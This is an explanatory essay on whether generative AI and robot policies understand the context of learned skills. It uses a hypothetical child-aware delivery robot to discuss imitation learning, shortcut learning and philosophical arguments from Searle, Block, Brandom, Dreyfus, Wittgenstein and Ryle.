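# Can generative AI understand when and why its learned skills apply?

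## A robot that slows near children: skill, context and prompting

Generative AI systems are neural networks that engineers train on large collections of examples to produce new text, images or movements of the same kind. Such a system can learn a skill, meaning a way of producing a suitable output for a kind of input, and can reproduce it on request. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and roboticists disagree about whether it can also understand the context in which the skill applies, meaning which features of a situation determine whether it calls for the skill, and why. People who have a skill usually also understand when and why to use it. For example, a driver who brakes outside a school can explain why, and drives differently when the school is shut for the summer. Training a neural network to perform a skill does not guarantee that it will also gain this understanding.

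Suppose a small delivery robot runs along the pavement of a shopping street at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace. Its makers want it to slow down near children, so for some weeks human operators drive it by remote control and drop to 0.5 m/s whenever a child is close. A network trained on the recordings then takes over the driving, and the robot slows near children. Does it understand when to slow, and why? This robot is invented, although engineers have built real robots and cars that slow for people. It is a useful example because reducing speed is a simple skill, so almost all the difficulty lies in the context.

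### From demonstrations to movement

Each recording pairs what the cameras showed with what the operator did. The network has many adjustable values, called weights, that determine how it turns an image into a speed. Suppose the network outputs 1.4 m/s for a frame with a child in it, where the operator had chosen 0.5 m/s. The training program calculates the error, 0.9 m/s, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. It repeats this over many frames, many times, until the outputs are close to the operators' choices. Roboticists call this behavioural cloning, and *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes it as simply predicting the expert's action from the observation. The program compares only speeds and has no measure of danger to children.

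Driving adds two complications. The first is that once the robot drives itself, its movements determine what the camera shows next, so it can drift into situations that no operator recorded. Fresh images help it correct small deviations, but, as *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out, they do not ensure that the demonstrations cover every unfamiliar situation. The second is that one situation may allow several good responses. If a child stands in the middle of the pavement, some operators will pass on the left and some on the right, and a network that learned the average would steer straight at the child. A generative model learns the range of suitable movements and produces one of them.

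Language models learn in much the same way from text. As Keller and Eisenmann (2026) describe in *Understanding Large Language Models*, a model usually first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across huge quantities of text. Developers then tune it on examples of instructions followed well and on the preferences of human raters. A prompt is the input a trained model responds to, which can be a user's typed instruction, a camera image or both. It ordinarily leaves the network's weights unchanged and selects among the things that training has made the network able to do.

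Many robots that take instructions in words now run on vision-language-action models, or VLAs. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that takes images and a natural-language instruction and directly generates control commands. The definition excludes systems that only pick from a list of ready-made skills. *Vision Language Action Models in Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes the steps inside a VLA. Encoders turn the image, the instruction and the robot's joint readings into tokens. A transformer, the network design behind language models, combines the tokens, and an output stage converts the result into velocities or joint torques.

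A current example is π0.7, from the company Physical Intelligence (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026, *π0.7*). It builds on a model that other developers had already trained on images and text, and has about 5 billion weights in total. It takes in up to four camera views and generates 50 small movement steps at a time. The robot carries out 15 or 25 of these before switching to a new batch. The paper's sample prompt gives a task (peel vegetables), the immediate step (pick up the peeler), and other fields, including a speed of 8000, a quality of 5 and "mistake: false". The speed is the length of the whole task in time steps, so a larger number means slower work. Each training recording, good or bad, came with its true values for these fields, so a user who sets them later gets the corresponding kind of movement.

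The pavement robot could therefore slow down in two quite different ways. An operator might notice children ahead and send a prompt that asks for slow driving. Here the robot supplies the skill, and a human being supplies the judgement that the situation calls for it. Or the prompt might read only "deliver this parcel", and the slowing might come from what the cameras pick up. Only the second arrangement puts the robot's grasp of context in question. (Robotics papers, the one on π0.7 included, often use "context" for the prompt itself, which is a much narrower thing.)

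A model can also state a reason without acting on it. Asked why a robot should slow near children, a language model will write that children are unpredictable and hard to see, but writing this is a different skill from slowing down. A VLA inherits much of its network from a model trained on text, so the same weights may hold both skills, but testing is needed to find out whether the ability to give the reason has any influence on whether the robot slows.

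### Several rules, one set of demonstrations

The operators slowed near children. The children in their recordings, however, had other things in common. They were short and mostly upright, and nearly all of them were on the stretch of pavement outside a nursery school. At least three rules would reproduce the operators' behaviour:

- slow when a small upright shape is in view;
- slow in the places where the demonstrators slowed;
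- slow because children may run out unseen, wherever that is so.

All three give nearly the same speeds on the recordings. The error is low whichever one the network has learned, so it does not indicate which.

De Haan and colleagues describe the classic example, in which two networks of identical design learn to drive a car from the same human demonstrations. One receives the view through the windscreen and the dashboard, while the other receives the same view with the dashboard masked out. Both reach a low training error. On the road, the masked version brakes for pedestrians, but the version with the dashboard brakes only when the dashboard's brake light is already on. In the recordings, that light was a perfect sign of braking because braking switched it on, and the network learned to treat this effect of braking as its cause.

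Testing on recordings held back from training does not reveal such mistakes, because the misleading sign is just as reliable in those recordings. De Haan and colleagues reprint results from an earlier experiment on driving in a video-game city, in which one network received a record of the car's own recent path and another did not. The network with the record predicted held-back demonstrations better, but when it drove, it averaged 6.49 collisions against 3.38 for the other.

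The same thing happens with instructions. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained π0, an ancestor of π0.7, on two batches of recordings, with one instruction always filmed from viewpoint A and another always from viewpoint B. When they gave it the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first, following the camera position instead of the words. This corresponds to the pavement robot learning the rule about places. Xing and colleagues add that neural networks tend to learn simpler patterns first, which suggests that training may favour the wrong rule when it is easier to learn, and a stretch of pavement is easier to recognise than a risk. Better data can weaken the effect. Ai and colleagues, who acknowledge the problem, report that π0.7 is considerably better than its predecessors at following instructions that go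 against the patterns in its training data.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes the general point that a model's behaviour in a given setting can be consistent with more than one goal. To tell these goals apart, one has to observe the model in a different setting.

### The reason for slowing

What the third rule amounts to depends on some simple mechanics. A robot that must stop travels a certain distance before its brakes act at all, and a further distance while they act. If v is its speed, t its reaction time and a its braking rate, then

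stopping distance = vt + v²/2a.

A robot that takes 0.3 s to react and brakes at 1.5 m/s² needs 1.2 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, covering 0.45 m before braking begins and 0.75 m during it. From 0.5 m/s it needs about 0.23 m, with 0.15 m before braking and 0.08 m during it. The reaction time and braking rate are illustrative, but the reaction time is plausible, since 15 steps of movement last 0.3 s on a robot that takes 50 steps a second.

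If a child steps out from behind a parked van 0.6 m ahead, the slower robot stops with more than a third of a metre to spare. The faster one has 0.15 m left when its brakes begin to act, and hits the child at over 1.3 m/s, barely slower than it was going before. It could have stopped in time only if it had already slowed to a little under 1 m/s when the child appeared. So a robot can have full reason to slow when no child is visible, because a parked van might hide one.

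*On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments* (Graubohm, Salem and colleagues, 2023) derives a speed limit for driverless cars passing parked vehicles. Its model assumes that any hidden space large enough to hold a person contains one, possibly a child, who is about to cross, and calculates the limit from reaction time and stopping distance. The paper notes that a standard European crash-avoidance test moves its child dummy out at 5 km/h, while even young children can run twice that fast. At 10 km/h, a child covers 0.83 m in the robot's 0.3 s reaction time.

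Even without worst-case assumptions, their calculated speeds are far lower than those of ordinary traffic, and they observe that prudent human drivers do not usually creep past every parked car. They want public debate about how much risk to accept. The context for the pavement robot therefore includes more than a formula. A robot that slowed at every van, hedge and doorway would be safe but nearly useless, and someone who understands the reason for slowing also has some sense of when that reason is too weak to count.

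### Five cases that separate the rules

Five situations distinguish between the rules. All are set on a street where the operators never drove, so a robot following the rule about places would keep its speed in each one.

| Case | Slow for small upright shapes | Slow where the demonstrators slowed | Slow because children may run out unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A poster of a child in a shop window | Slows | Keeps speed | Keeps speed |
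| A child-sized mannequin outside a clothes shop | Slows | Keeps speed | Keeps speed, once it is clear that the figure is a dummy |
| An adult kneeling to tie a shoelace | Slows | Keeps speed | Keeps speed |
| A ball rolling out from behind a parked van | Keeps speed | Keeps speed | Slows |
| A toddler about to fall, whom only a faster robot could catch | Slows | Keeps speed | Slows, although the purpose of slowing now calls for speed |

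No single case is enough to test the robot. One that follows the rule about places responds correctly to the poster, the mannequin and the kneeling adult, but only by accident, and it fails the test with the ball. A robot that brakes at everything would pass that test and fail the other three, so the cases where slowing is wrong matter as much as those where it is right. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. When they left scenes without a pedestrian out of a driving model's training, its collision record improved, but only because the model braked indiscriminately.

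Some of the cases also need careful interpretation. A robot that slows for the mannequin may have the right rule but mistake the mannequin for a person, as people sometimes do. If it slows at first and speeds up once the figure is plainly plastic, that counts in its favour. The kneeling adult is as short as a child but much less likely to dash into the road, and German law draws a similar distinction. Graubohm and colleagues report that drivers in Germany may trust pedestrians to follow the traffic rules to a certain extent, but only if those pedestrians are adults who show no clear signs of impaired judgement.

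*Bootstrapping Developmental AIs* (Stefik and Price, 2024) also uses a rolling ball. Its example is a ball rolling down a sidewalk, which self-driving cars should slow down for because children, adults or pets may chase it into the street. The van adds a hidden space from which a child may come. Nothing in view looks like a child, so whatever makes the robot slow has to connect the ball with someone who is not there yet. That connection could still be shallow. If the operators often slowed for balls in the training examples, the robot may have learned only to slow for balls, and the case would test nothing. Whether any case is a fair test depends on what was in the training examples.

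The toddler is the hardest, because the third rule gives the wrong answer too. Operators slow down near children in order to keep them from harm, and here keeping a child from harm requires speed. No recording shows an operator accelerating towards a child, so close imitation of the recorded speeds will not produce it. One has to go behind the rule to its purpose. (Whether a manufacturer should let a heavy machine act on such a judgement is a separate matter, and a cautious one might well forbid it.)

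### Look-up tables and rules

Much of the dispute turns on a contrast between two ways of producing the same behaviour. A look-up table pairs each listed input with a stored output and does nothing else. A rule is a procedure that yields an output for inputs nobody listed. For the robot, a table might contain two lines: with a hidden space 0.6 m ahead, drive at 0.96 m/s; with one 1.2 m ahead, drive at 1.5 m/s. It has no entry for 0.9 m. The stopping-distance formula, turned round to give the highest safe speed for a distance d, is

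v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at,

and for 0.9 m this comes to about 1.25 m/s.

If rain halves the braking rate to 0.75 m/s², every line of the table is wrong, but the formula needs only one value changed, and the safe speed at 0.6 m falls to 0.75 m/s. An engineer could add a second table for wet days and a third for ice. With enough entries, the table would match the formula in every case anyone tried. The philosopher Ned Block used an imaginary machine of this type to argue that behaviour alone does not establish intelligence. No one could build such a table for a camera-driven robot, because even a picture of only ten by ten black or white dots can take more than 10³⁰ forms.

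A trained network fits neither description neatly. It has far too few weights to list a response to every possible image, so it must treat many images alike. It often succeeds on cases it was not trained on, which researchers call generalisation. But it can also retrieve, or reproduce a response stored in training, when the case requires a different one. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the bottle that a simulated robot arm had learned to pick up, and the arm still made the grasping motion where the bottle used to stand.

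A network can also learn the wrong rule. One that slows for small upright shapes computes its response afresh for each image, so it generalises well to children it has never encountered, in clothes that no recording contained. But it will also slow for a poster of a child, because the poster shows the same kind of shape.

### Where the positions part

One question is whether the network stores its responses or works them out. Critics of these systems often suspect that they store them, because training rewards only resemblance to the examples. Keller and Eisenmann reply that this argument misunderstands optimisation, because a simple training target does not imply that a network reaches it by simple means. That seems right, but it doesn't establish which means a particular network has found, and for the pavement robot we can't tell from the recordings alone.

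People also differ over how much a robot must adapt the skill to circumstances before that counts as understanding. A robot that handles the ball but not the rain has grasped something, and one that handles both may still drive slowly past the falling toddler. Those who tie understanding to ability tend to treat it as a matter of degree, with no sharp point at which it begins. If a robot passed all five cases, they would devise harder ones.

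Suppose the robot passes those tests as well. More testing helps least with the question of whether understanding requires anything beyond performance, since people who disagree about it may agree about everything the robot does. Some would say that the robot understands and that no question remains. Others would want to examine the network to see whether something inside it corresponds to hidden children and stopping distances, and guides the robot's speed. Others hold that a machine cannot grasp why slowing matters, however well it drives, if a collision is no worse for it than a clear road. Still others hold that "understanding" covers several different achievements, and that the robot may have some and lack the rest.

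## The case that reproducing a learned skill is not understanding

On some views, a robot could slow near children in every test its makers devised and still understand nothing about when to slow or why. Philosophers worked out the main arguments for this long before such robots existed. Two of the arguments, from the early 1980s, describe imaginary machines that behave like people but, according to the philosophers who imagined them, have no understanding or intelligence. Another relies on the difference between responding reliably to a thing and having a concept of it, and another concerns how anyone can tell which features of a situation matter. These are different objections, though people often confuse them, and a better robot would overcome some but not others.

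### The Chinese room

The best-known argument applies to computer programs in general. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) set out to refute what he called strong AI, the claim that a computer literally understands things simply because it runs the right program. His example was software from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but software of this kind could answer that he did not, because it held information about what usually happens in restaurants.

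Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese and sits in a locked room with several batches of Chinese writing. He follows rules in English for which symbols to hand out in response to which others, and the rules identify each symbol by its shape alone. The people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and what he hands back "answers", but he does not know this. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still does not understand a word of Chinese.

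The argument has three premises:

1. A program consists of operations on symbols, which it identifies only by their form.
2. A person could carry out any such program, and produce all the right outputs, without understanding what the symbols mean.
3. If running the program were enough for understanding, that person would understand.

It follows that running a program is never enough by itself.

We can apply this to the delivery robot by imagining the man inside it. He receives numbers from the camera and follows instructions to multiply them by other numbers, add up the results and pass on a few of them to set the speed of the wheels. If the network has 5 billion weights, as π0.7 does, he would need nearly 160 years to use each weight once at one multiplication a second. But if he worked fast enough, the robot would slow near children exactly as before, and he still wouldn't know that there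 was a street outside, let alone a child in it.

Searle concludes that the computer has no understanding at all, not even the partial understanding he has of German. He compares such machines to an automatic door, which people say "knows" when to open because of its photoelectric cell. He suggests that people talk this way because tools are extensions of their users' purposes. On this view, the robot has no reason of its own for slowing. The operators had a reason when they made the recordings, as did the makers when they chose what to record.

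Critics replied that the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered this "systems reply" by imagining that the man memorises everything and does the calculations in his head. The man then contains the whole system but still understands no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system doesn't either. He adds that if the right inputs and outputs with a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs would understand too, since one can describe a stomach as processing information.

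I find neither answer decisive, one might say on the critics' behalf, because a part can have properties that the whole lacks.

 

The man's failure to understand Chinese therefore doesn't show that nothing he contains understands it. The stomach example is a fair challenge, since the critics need some way to tell systems that understand from systems that merely process information. One possible requirement is that the system's internal states affect one another as a person's thoughts do, which nobody would claim of a stomach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains that the argument's wider target is functionalism, the view that causal roles define mental states and that the material filling those roles does not matter. A functionalist can agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese and still deny that this shows anything about the system.

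A second reply applies more closely to the delivery robot. Critics said that if the program were put in a machine with cameras and limbs, its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for. Searle remarks that this "robot reply" already concedes his main point, because it adds causal relations with the world to handling symbols. He then puts the man in the robot, as above. Some of the symbols now come from a camera and others drive motors, but the man can't tell, so nothing has changed for him.

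The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links the robot reply to causal theories of reference, on which a word or an inner state is about whatever it has the right causal connection to. If such a theory is correct, the man's ignorance matters little. A nerve cell in a driver's eye doesn't know that it is responding to a child either. But a camera alone does not settle what the robot's inner states are about. In the recordings, children, small upright shapes and one stretch of pavement nearly always came together, so a state that arose in training could have a connection to any of them. (Stevan Harnad's version of this difficulty, the symbol-grounding problem, belongs with the question of whether understanding needs a body.)

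Other critics proposed simulating a Chinese speaker's brain, neuron by neuron. Searle replaced the neurons with water pipes, had the man open and close the valves, and again found no understanding. When critics combined all these proposals into one robot, with a simulated brain and behaviour indistinguishable from a human's, he agreed that it would be rational, even irresistible, to attribute a mind to it if one knew nothing more about it. But he would stop doing so on learning that a formal program accounted for its behaviour.

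Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards human beings as machines that do. He requires a thinking machine to have causal powers equal to the brain's, and leaves it to science to find out whether other materials could have them. He does not identify those powers, so an engineer who accepted the argument would not know what to add to the robot. The argument also applies equally to a robot that brakes at posters and one that handles all five test cases. If it succeeds, neither robot understands when to slow, and the difference between them must be described as something other than understanding.

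### A machine made of stored answers

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, denies that intelligence, by which he means the possession of thought or reason, is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. He allows that people may one day build an intelligent machine, presumably by giving it ways of learning and solving problems.

Block's counterexample is a machine that holds conversations by looking them up. A large and clever team lists every conversation people could type in an hour in which one party always responds sensibly. The list is enormous but finite. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the second line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines and does the same again. To keep the answers consistent, the programmers might write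 what one particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would have said. The machine could talk sensibly for an hour on any subject, yet Block thinks it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of anything clever it says, such as a good pun.

Block compares the machine with a man called Jones, who seems to play brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once but is only copying each one's moves in the game against the other. Block adds in a note that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no clever programmers to copy from, because all it does is search a list.

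He extends the idea to robots. An eye that delivers pictures made of black and white dots can deliver only a finite number of sequences in an hour, so programmers could in principle write down a response to each. A delivery robot built this way would pass all five test cases, and would even speed up to catch the falling toddler if the programmers had chosen the right response to those pictures. In that case a programmer, rather than the robot, would have understood why the situation called for speed, perhaps years earlier.

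In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) consider this a better match than the Chinese room for present worries about "mere retrieval". They also show why a test score alone is not enough to identify retrieval, using the example of two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks up past observations and gets 83% of the test right. The other uses Newton's formula and gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. Only the lower-scoring system represents how distance depends on time.

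Could a large language model be a machine of Block's kind? The numbers rule it out. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, the number of possible strings of 20 words is

50,000²⁰ = 5²⁰ × 10⁸⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10⁹³,

or about 10⁹⁴. A very large network has something like 10¹² weights. (Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, mention a rumour that GPT-4 has well over a trillion.) If the network were a table of all these strings, each weight would have to hold about 10⁸² of them.

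Most of those strings are gibberish, so a fairer count is smaller. Block cites an estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, arbitrarily as he says, that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. That is still a thousand sentences for every weight, and a conversation of 100 such sentences could go in 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) describes how the same growth in combinations limited older statistical models of language. Covering every sequence of ten words from a vocabulary of 100,000 could take 10⁵⁰ separate values, so those models usually used only about three words at a time. Neural networks instead learn a function that gives probabilities even for sequences that never occurred in training.

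A working network must therefore compress by exploiting regularities in its inputs, unlike the imaginary machine. This difference doesn't refute Block. He is attacking a definition of intelligence, so his machine only needs to be logically possible. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, does challenge his conclusion by attributing the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes. If that is right, the machine's conversation must fall short somewhere, and the example no longer shows that perfect behaviour is possible without intelligence.

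But compression is far from understanding. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA imitated a psychiatrist in the 1960s. Block describes a version, two hundred lines long, that searches for key words such as "father" and turns the user's sentence into a question, or gives a stock remark when it finds none. It can respond to any sentence without a table of sentences, yet it understands none of them. Similarly, the rule "slow for small upright shapes" compresses millions of street scenes into a few words, but it fails for the poster and the ball. A network's understanding depends on whether it has kept the regularities that make slowing necessary, such as those involving hidden spaces and stopping distances.

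The calculation also allows for a system that combines stored answers with simple rules. Millière and Buckner report that deep networks can memorise the answers to millions of examples with random labels, where there is no principle to discover. Block suggested that a modest stock of conversations and some tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, because people get bored and stop listening. A robot might store the common street scenes and handle the rest with crude rules. Millière and Buckner propose treating pure retrieval as a null hypothesis, to be rejected only when there is evidence against it. They think there is already such evidence for language models, which blend patterns from their training into new text. One way to check whether a system is only retrieving answers is to test it on altered versions of familiar tasks.

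### Responding to red and having the concept

Wilfrid Sellars argued in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956) that having the concept of green involves knowing in what circumstances one can tell a thing's colour by looking, and therefore having many other concepts as well. In his example, John sells ties in a shop that has just installed electric lighting. He calls a tie green, but a friend takes it outside and they see that it is blue. John's eyes and training are as good as before, but he has to learn that the new lights make some blue things look green.

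Robert Brandom built on this in *Making It Explicit* (1994). A trainer can teach a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but Brandom denies that it has the concept of red or is making a claim. Iron responds reliably to damp by rusting, and nobody thinks it has a concept of damp. The parrot does not grasp what follows from its remark or what the remark rules out. Someone who claims that a thing is red is committed to its being coloured, and cannot consistently add that it is green all over.

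By this standard, the robot's slowing is not enough, however reliable it is. If a state in the network arises when a child comes into view, and its only effect is to reduce speed, Brandom would class it with the parrot's squawk. To treat "a child is near" as a reason, the robot would have to connect it with other beliefs and actions. It should leave more room when passing and expect that other children may follow. If the child turns out to be a mannequin, it should drop the belief and any conclusions it drew from it. It should also be able to infer that a child is near from indirect evidence, as the case of the ball behind the van requires. Sellars's tie shop example suggests that the robot should also trust its camera less when the sun is low.

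Language models now draw inferences like these in text. A model asked what follows from a child being near will give most of the list above and explain why that is incompatible with an empty pavement. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes a related defence by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill, who hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Text contains a lot of information about such relations. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that text can't be enough. Their dispute belongs with the question of grounding.

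This reply counters the comparison with a parrot, but it is less secure than it looks, because van Duijn and colleagues also report cases in which a model defined a rhyme scheme correctly and then failed to follow it. For the reply to hold for a robot that runs on a vision-language-action (VLA) model, the inferences would also have to affect how the robot drives.

Brandom asks for more than inference. On his account, a speaker who asserts something commits to justifying the claim if challenged, and authorises others to rely on it. Speakers also keep track of one another's commitments and hold one another to them. A language model can come close to this within a single conversation. It defends a claim when a user questions it, withdraws the claim when the defence fails, and points out that the user said something different earlier. In a new conversation, the same model may assert the opposite,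 and its earlier claims don't bind it. Engineers can partly fix this by giving the model a record of past exchanges, which van Duijn and colleagues compare to a notebook.

Responsibility is harder to supply. If the robot reports that it has seen a child and then hits her, people will hold its maker or operator responsible. Brandom treats commitments as social statuses that depend on how participants in a practice treat one another, so his account doesn't permanently exclude machines. But besides giving reasons fluently, a machine would have to take part in a practice in which people treated its claims as its own commitments. At present, people mostly attribute those commitments to the company.

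A skill may not need all this. A dog can be gentle with babies without making any claims about them, and an experienced driver brakes outside a school before putting anything into words. Sellars and Brandom can reply that the driver, unlike the dog, could give reasons if asked. But this makes their standard a better test of whether the robot has the concept of a child than of whether it can tell when to slow down.

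### Which features matter

Hubert Dreyfus thought that skilled people mostly don't rely on reasons or rules. He and his brother Stuart described how a learner driver starts by following rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, while an expert responds to the whole situation without consulting rules. His doubts about machines began with the programs of the 1960s, which depended on explicit rules.

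In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Hubert Dreyfus used the example of betting on horses. A program could use each horse's age, jockey and past results, and might do well. But now and then something else decides the race, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between jockey and owner. A programmer could add these, but countless other facts might matter on some occasion, and nearly all of them are irrelevant on any given day. The program therefore needs a rule for telling which facts matter now. That rule will hold only in certain situations, so the program needs a further rule for recognising those situations, which has the same problem.

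The robot's makers would soon run into this problem if they tried to write the rule for slowing by hand. They might begin with "slow when a child is within five metres". A child behind a fence is no reason to slow, unless the fence has a gap. The gap doesn't matter if the child is asleep in a pushchair, but it does if the pushchair is rolling. Each exception adds a feature whose importance depends on other features, and no list of exceptions includes a way to tell when it is complete. According to Dreyfus, people avoid this regress because they have bodies, needs and things to do, which make some features of a situation stand out to them already, so they never start from neutral facts.

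A trained network contains no such list of rules, and it lets context affect what each feature contributes. Millière and Buckner explain how self-attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, lets a model weigh different parts of its input when it processes each word, for example to work out what "it" refers to. Schüle gives the example of "play", which a model represents differently in "the children play" and in "theatrical play". The model learns this weighting in training, without a programmer writing rules for either case, and the weighting can change with everything else in the input.

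So networks do seem to escape the regress in the form that troubled programmers, and the Dreyfus brothers largely accepted this. In *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), they welcomed neural networks as a sign that a system could become skilled without a theory of its subject. But they thought the problem of relevance returned when a network had to generalise. A network should respond to new cases as it did to old ones of the same type, and the brothers asked what makes cases "the same type". When a network gives an unexpected response, its designer says that it has failed to generalise, but one could equally say that it has generalised correctly from a different idea of the type, which fits the examples just as well.

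On this view, a pavement robot that slows for a kneeling adult does so because it has grouped the adult with the children by height, not because it has malfunctioned. The network in the experiment by de Haan and colleagues relied on the dashboard light in much the same way.

The brothers concluded that a network would share our sense of which generalisations are appropriate only if it resembled us closely. It would need a brain-like design and, to learn for itself as people do, human needs, emotions and a body that could be harmed. This is discouraging for the makers of the delivery robot, but one part of the argument is stronger than the other. The brothers were right that examples alone do not determine how to generalise from them, and the later experiments on shortcuts support this. Their claim about what else a network would need is a prediction, made before anyone had trained networks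 on a large share of what people have written and photographed. Such data reflects much of the human sense of which things are alike. A network trained on thousands of accounts of children running after balls may connect the ball with a child without any experience of chasing one.

A follower of the Dreyfus brothers can reply that this sense of relevance comes from human records and will fail in situations that people have not written about or photographed. The disagreement is then about how well the robot does on unfamiliar streets, which experiments can test.

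### What better behaviour could settle

Suppose the robot does well there too. It slows for the ball, allows for the rain, ignores the poster, speeds up for the toddler, and keeps responding sensibly to cases nobody foresaw. Dreyfus's argument would then lose most of its force. He might still maintain that the robot copes differently from people, but his original charge was that it could not cope, and a long enough record of success in unfamiliar situations would answer that.

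Engineers can also use behavioural tests to check, in part, whether the robot grasps what follows from a child being near. They can see whether it uses that information in several ways, discards it when the evidence changes, and acts on the reasons it states. They can't test this way whether it has made a commitment, because that depends partly on whether people come to treat it as answerable for what it says.

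No performance would satisfy Block, because his imaginary machine could match it. But he objects to a particular kind of process, so one can answer him by examining the network and showing that it does more than search a store of answers. Neither kind of evidence would satisfy Searle. He would grant that the robot behaves perfectly and that its network contains an intricate model of the street, but reply that a man who knew nothing of streets could have done all the arithmetic. Anyone who disagrees has to dispute his premises, above all the assumption that if the man doesn't understand, nothing does.

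## The case that a flexible enough skill is understanding

A driving instructor says that a learner understands junctions after she has watched him handle several well, including some awkward ones, and expects him to handle others. On the ability account of understanding, being able to do this is all there is to understanding junctions. Similarly, understanding when to slow near children means being able to respond correctly to children, and to things that merely look like them, across a wide enough range of streets. A robot that could do this would understand when to slow, whatever its network was made of. Searle's Chinese room argument shows at most that someone can carry out a computation without having the ability.

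### Going on correctly

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil learning to write series of numbers. The teacher guides the pupil's hand through the digits from 0 to 9, then checks whether he can continue alone. If he writes digits in no particular order, the lesson may end there. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, his mistake is systematic, and we are tempted to say he has misunderstood. If he continues as we would, into the tens and the hundreds, we say he has mastered the system. Wittgenstein asks how far the pupil must get before we can say this, and answers that nobody can state a limit.

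Wittgenstein uses a second example to answer the objection that the numbers are only a product of the understanding, which is itself a state of the pupil's mind. One person writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, while another watches and suddenly says that he can go on. Perhaps he thought of the formula n² + n − 1, noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, or just felt that the series was easy. He may go on to write 41 in any of these cases, so understanding the series can't consist in any one of them. Thinking of the formula isn't even enough, because it could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. The watcher is entitled to say "now I can go on" because of his situation, for example that he has learned algebra and used such formulae before. We judge whether he was right by what he does next.

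The closest equivalent to this in a robot would be a language model that produces the sentence "children may run out from behind parked vans" on request. By Wittgenstein's standard, the sentence is no better evidence of understanding than the formula unless the robot also goes on correctly, by slowing at vans on streets where no operator ever drove.

Wittgenstein also thinks it makes no sense to ask which word a pupil really read first, since learning to read is a change in how the pupil behaves. He thinks the question could make sense for a machine like a pianola, which might read only after someone had wired certain parts together. A trained network is more like the pupil, because training changes its responses a little at a time. There need not be a recording after which it suddenly understands children.

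### Habits and intelligent capacities

Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), came to a similar view by thinking about skills. A well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but we don't call them intelligent, because they meet a standard without applying it. Someone who acts intelligently tries to get things right, and so is ready to notice and correct slips and to build on what works.

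Ryle separates habits from intelligent capacities. People form habits by drill, as when a recruit repeats a rifle movement until he can do it in his sleep, and each performance copies the one before. They acquire intelligent capacities by training, which uses criticism and example to develop the pupil's own judgement, and each performance is "modified by its predecessors". Most adults walk along a pavement by habit, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, in a high wind, uses judgement as he tests the ground, prepares for emergencies and avoids repeating mistakes.

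The two also differ in how many forms they take. A habit is like the brittleness of glass, which is a tendency to do one thing (shatter) in one kind of situation (being struck). Ryle calls this a single-track disposition. Marksmanship shows itself in many ways. To find out whether a soldier hit the bull's eye by luck or by skill, we see whether he can get near it again when the wind strengthens, the range changes or the target moves. We might also listen to the advice he gives his neighbour.

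This distinguishes performing a skill from understanding its context without relying on anything hidden. Suppose two robots both slow to 0.5 m/s when a child comes out of a shop. Only the first would have done the same for a poster, and only the second would slow down to pass a parked van in the rain. Engineers can check these differences by setting up those situations. Ryle's example is a clown who trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, but at the right moment and where the children can see him. The audience applauds his skill, which no camera could record separately from the tumbling. Ryle thinks this is because a skill is not an event, so there is no second, secret performance in the clown's head.

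Ryle argues that an endless regress follows if using a skill well always requires consulting a rule first. On that view, a robot would need both the skill of slowing and a stored statement of when to slow, which it would consult before acting. But consulting a rule is itself something one can do well or badly. A man about to rescue a swimmer has to think of a suitable maxim and not, say, a recipe, and if choosing that maxim took a further maxim, he would never get to act. Even the right maxim is general, so he would still have to apply it to this swimmer and this current. Similarly, a soldier who agrees with Clausewitz's principles isn't a shrewd general unless he can also apply them in battle.

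Dreyfus used a related regress against programs made of explicit rules. Ryle's version also removes the demand that a trained robot contain a statement of which features matter, since a network can respond to the right features without one. His example is a boy who learns chess by watching others play. The boy makes permitted moves, avoids forbidden ones and protests when his opponent cheats, and on this evidence he knows how to play, although he can't state the rules.

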